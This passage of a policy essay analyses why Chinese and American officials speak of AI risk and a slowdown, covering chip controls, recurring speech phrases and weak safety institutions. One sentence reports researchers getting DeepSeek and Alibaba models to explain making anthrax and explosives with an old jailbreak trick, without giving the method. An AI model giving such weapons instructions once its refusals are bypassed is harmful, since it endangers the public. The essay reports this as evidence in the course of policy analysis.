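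The controls affect how much a slowdown is worth to China, even though they exist with or without one. Suppose China would gain 5 points from a mutual slowdown if the controls ended, because accidents would become less likely, but lose 7 if they stayed, because the United States would keep its lead and come out of the slowdown with far more chips. A more hostile Chinese government might lose 5 points in the first case and 17 in the second. Both governments would reject Amodei's version, in which the controls stay, so an observer could not tell from a rejection which one was in power. Only the less hostile government would accept a slowdown that also lifted the controls, but nobody has offered one.

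Other evidence suggests broader opposition. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He added that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. That objection would apply to a slowdown with or without chip controls. Gao does not speak for the government, but his view is closer to a refusal than anything the Foreign Ministry has said.

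### Routine balancing language

Specialists interpreted Ding's answer at Davos in 2025 very differently. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) led with it as a top official's warning against unchecked competition, while Trivium China thought Ding was repeating existing positions. If Trivium's reading fits the speeches as a whole, their wording should change little from year to year, and much of it is indeed old.

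| Phrase or theme | Earlier source | Later speech |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in law, security, employment and ethics | Xi's letter to the first WAIC, 2018 | Li, July 2024 |
| AI "always under human control" | Expert committee's ethical norms, 2021 | Xi, October 2023 and July 2026 |
| Encouragement of open source | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Xi, July 2026 |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Xi, July 2026 |
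| Inherent and secondary risks | Regulators' framework, September 2025 | Xi, July 2026 |

The first row is the best evidence for this explanation. Xi's letter, which Thome quotes, listed "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. Six years later Li listed the first four in the same order, although by then ChatGPT had appeared and Chinese companies had built rivals to it.

But the wording did change in 2026. Sheehan marked 29 passages in Xi's speech and called many of them standard, but he found the closing lines on adapting to change and preventing loss of control "significantly stronger than normal". Xi introduced those lines with an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes. Sheehan wondered whether Xi was hinting that China's approach to AI could change if the technology did, though he warned that he might be reading too much into it.

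The table also suggests that new wording starts with experts or regulators. They used the phrases about human control and about inherent and secondary risks one or two years before Xi used them abroad. The pattern rests on only a few phrases, but it fits the idea that scientists influence what leaders say. If it continues, some wording from the regulators' 2026 framework, such as its concern that AI's speed could put it beyond human control, may appear in a leader's speech by 2028.

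Official Chinese speech can be informative, though some sceptics argue that it never is. In July 2025 Li proposed a world AI organisation, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Officials can be reliable about what China plans to build or fund, even if they reveal little about what it would give up.

Leaders' words also have effects inside China. Sheehan points out that officials and researchers quote Xi to win regulatory fights and research grants, so his mention of loss of control could bring money and influence to people who work on it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that most of Chinese experts' warnings are in Chinese, on local platforms or at events with only Chinese audiences. This suggests that the experts are not just performing for foreigners, but leaders may not share their views.

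The other half of the explanation is that little has been done to back up the speeches. After WAIC 2025, Singer and his co-authors wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that China's safety association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and that it served mainly as a voice for foreign audiences. They also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. Colville's team got DeepSeek and Alibaba models to explain how to make anthrax and explosives, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier.

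Chinese AI companies have taken further safety steps since Xi's speech. In September and October 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Thorbecke wrote in December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. The companies may have been responding to foreign customers, or to the danger of the models, as much as to Xi. None of these steps slows the development of the next model.

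### Which explanations can be true together

A government can fear an AI accident, want to lead other countries and sell its models to Indonesia, and want American chip controls lifted, and a single speech can serve all three purposes. Different parts of the government may also have different priorities. Lee says the state security ministry and the internet regulator favor control, while the planning and industry ministries favor speed. A leader's speech has to satisfy all of them, so its language would be balanced even if each ministry had strong views.

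Routine language is also compatible with the other explanations if it is a habit of style, since speechwriters can express a new worry in old phrases. But the changes of 2026 rule out the possibility that the speeches are *only* routine. The explanation that China wants to slow a rival fits worst with the rest, since a government with that aim would be unlikely to pass up every chance to call for a slowdown.

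The best explanation is probably that a bid for leadership determines most of the speeches' content, standard phrases supply most of the wording, and growing concern about AI risk accounts for what was new in 2026.

### The same test for American officials

On the same scale, American officials have opposed slowing down more openly than Chinese ones. On 13 September Donald Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay ahead, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Lee reports that Trump later called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that America had to stay ahead.

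If Mao's failure to answer counts against China, these refusals should count more heavily against the United States. Before he met Xi, Trump said that China's position was also to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Chinese readouts of their talks do not confirm this.

The American calls for a slowdown came from company executives, and the US government rejected them. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained that talk of "winning the AI race" had come to dominate policy discussions in Washington. That is a fair description, but Xi Jinping also told the Politburo how China could "win superiority" in AI, and the main difference is that American leaders say such things in public.

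Each side's reluctance also gives the other an excuse. Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. In Global Times, Ma Jihua raised the same doubt about whether American companies would really slow down. Sheehan agrees that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. But he doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, coming second would be less disastrous than officials in both capitals assume, and slowing down would be less risky for either country.
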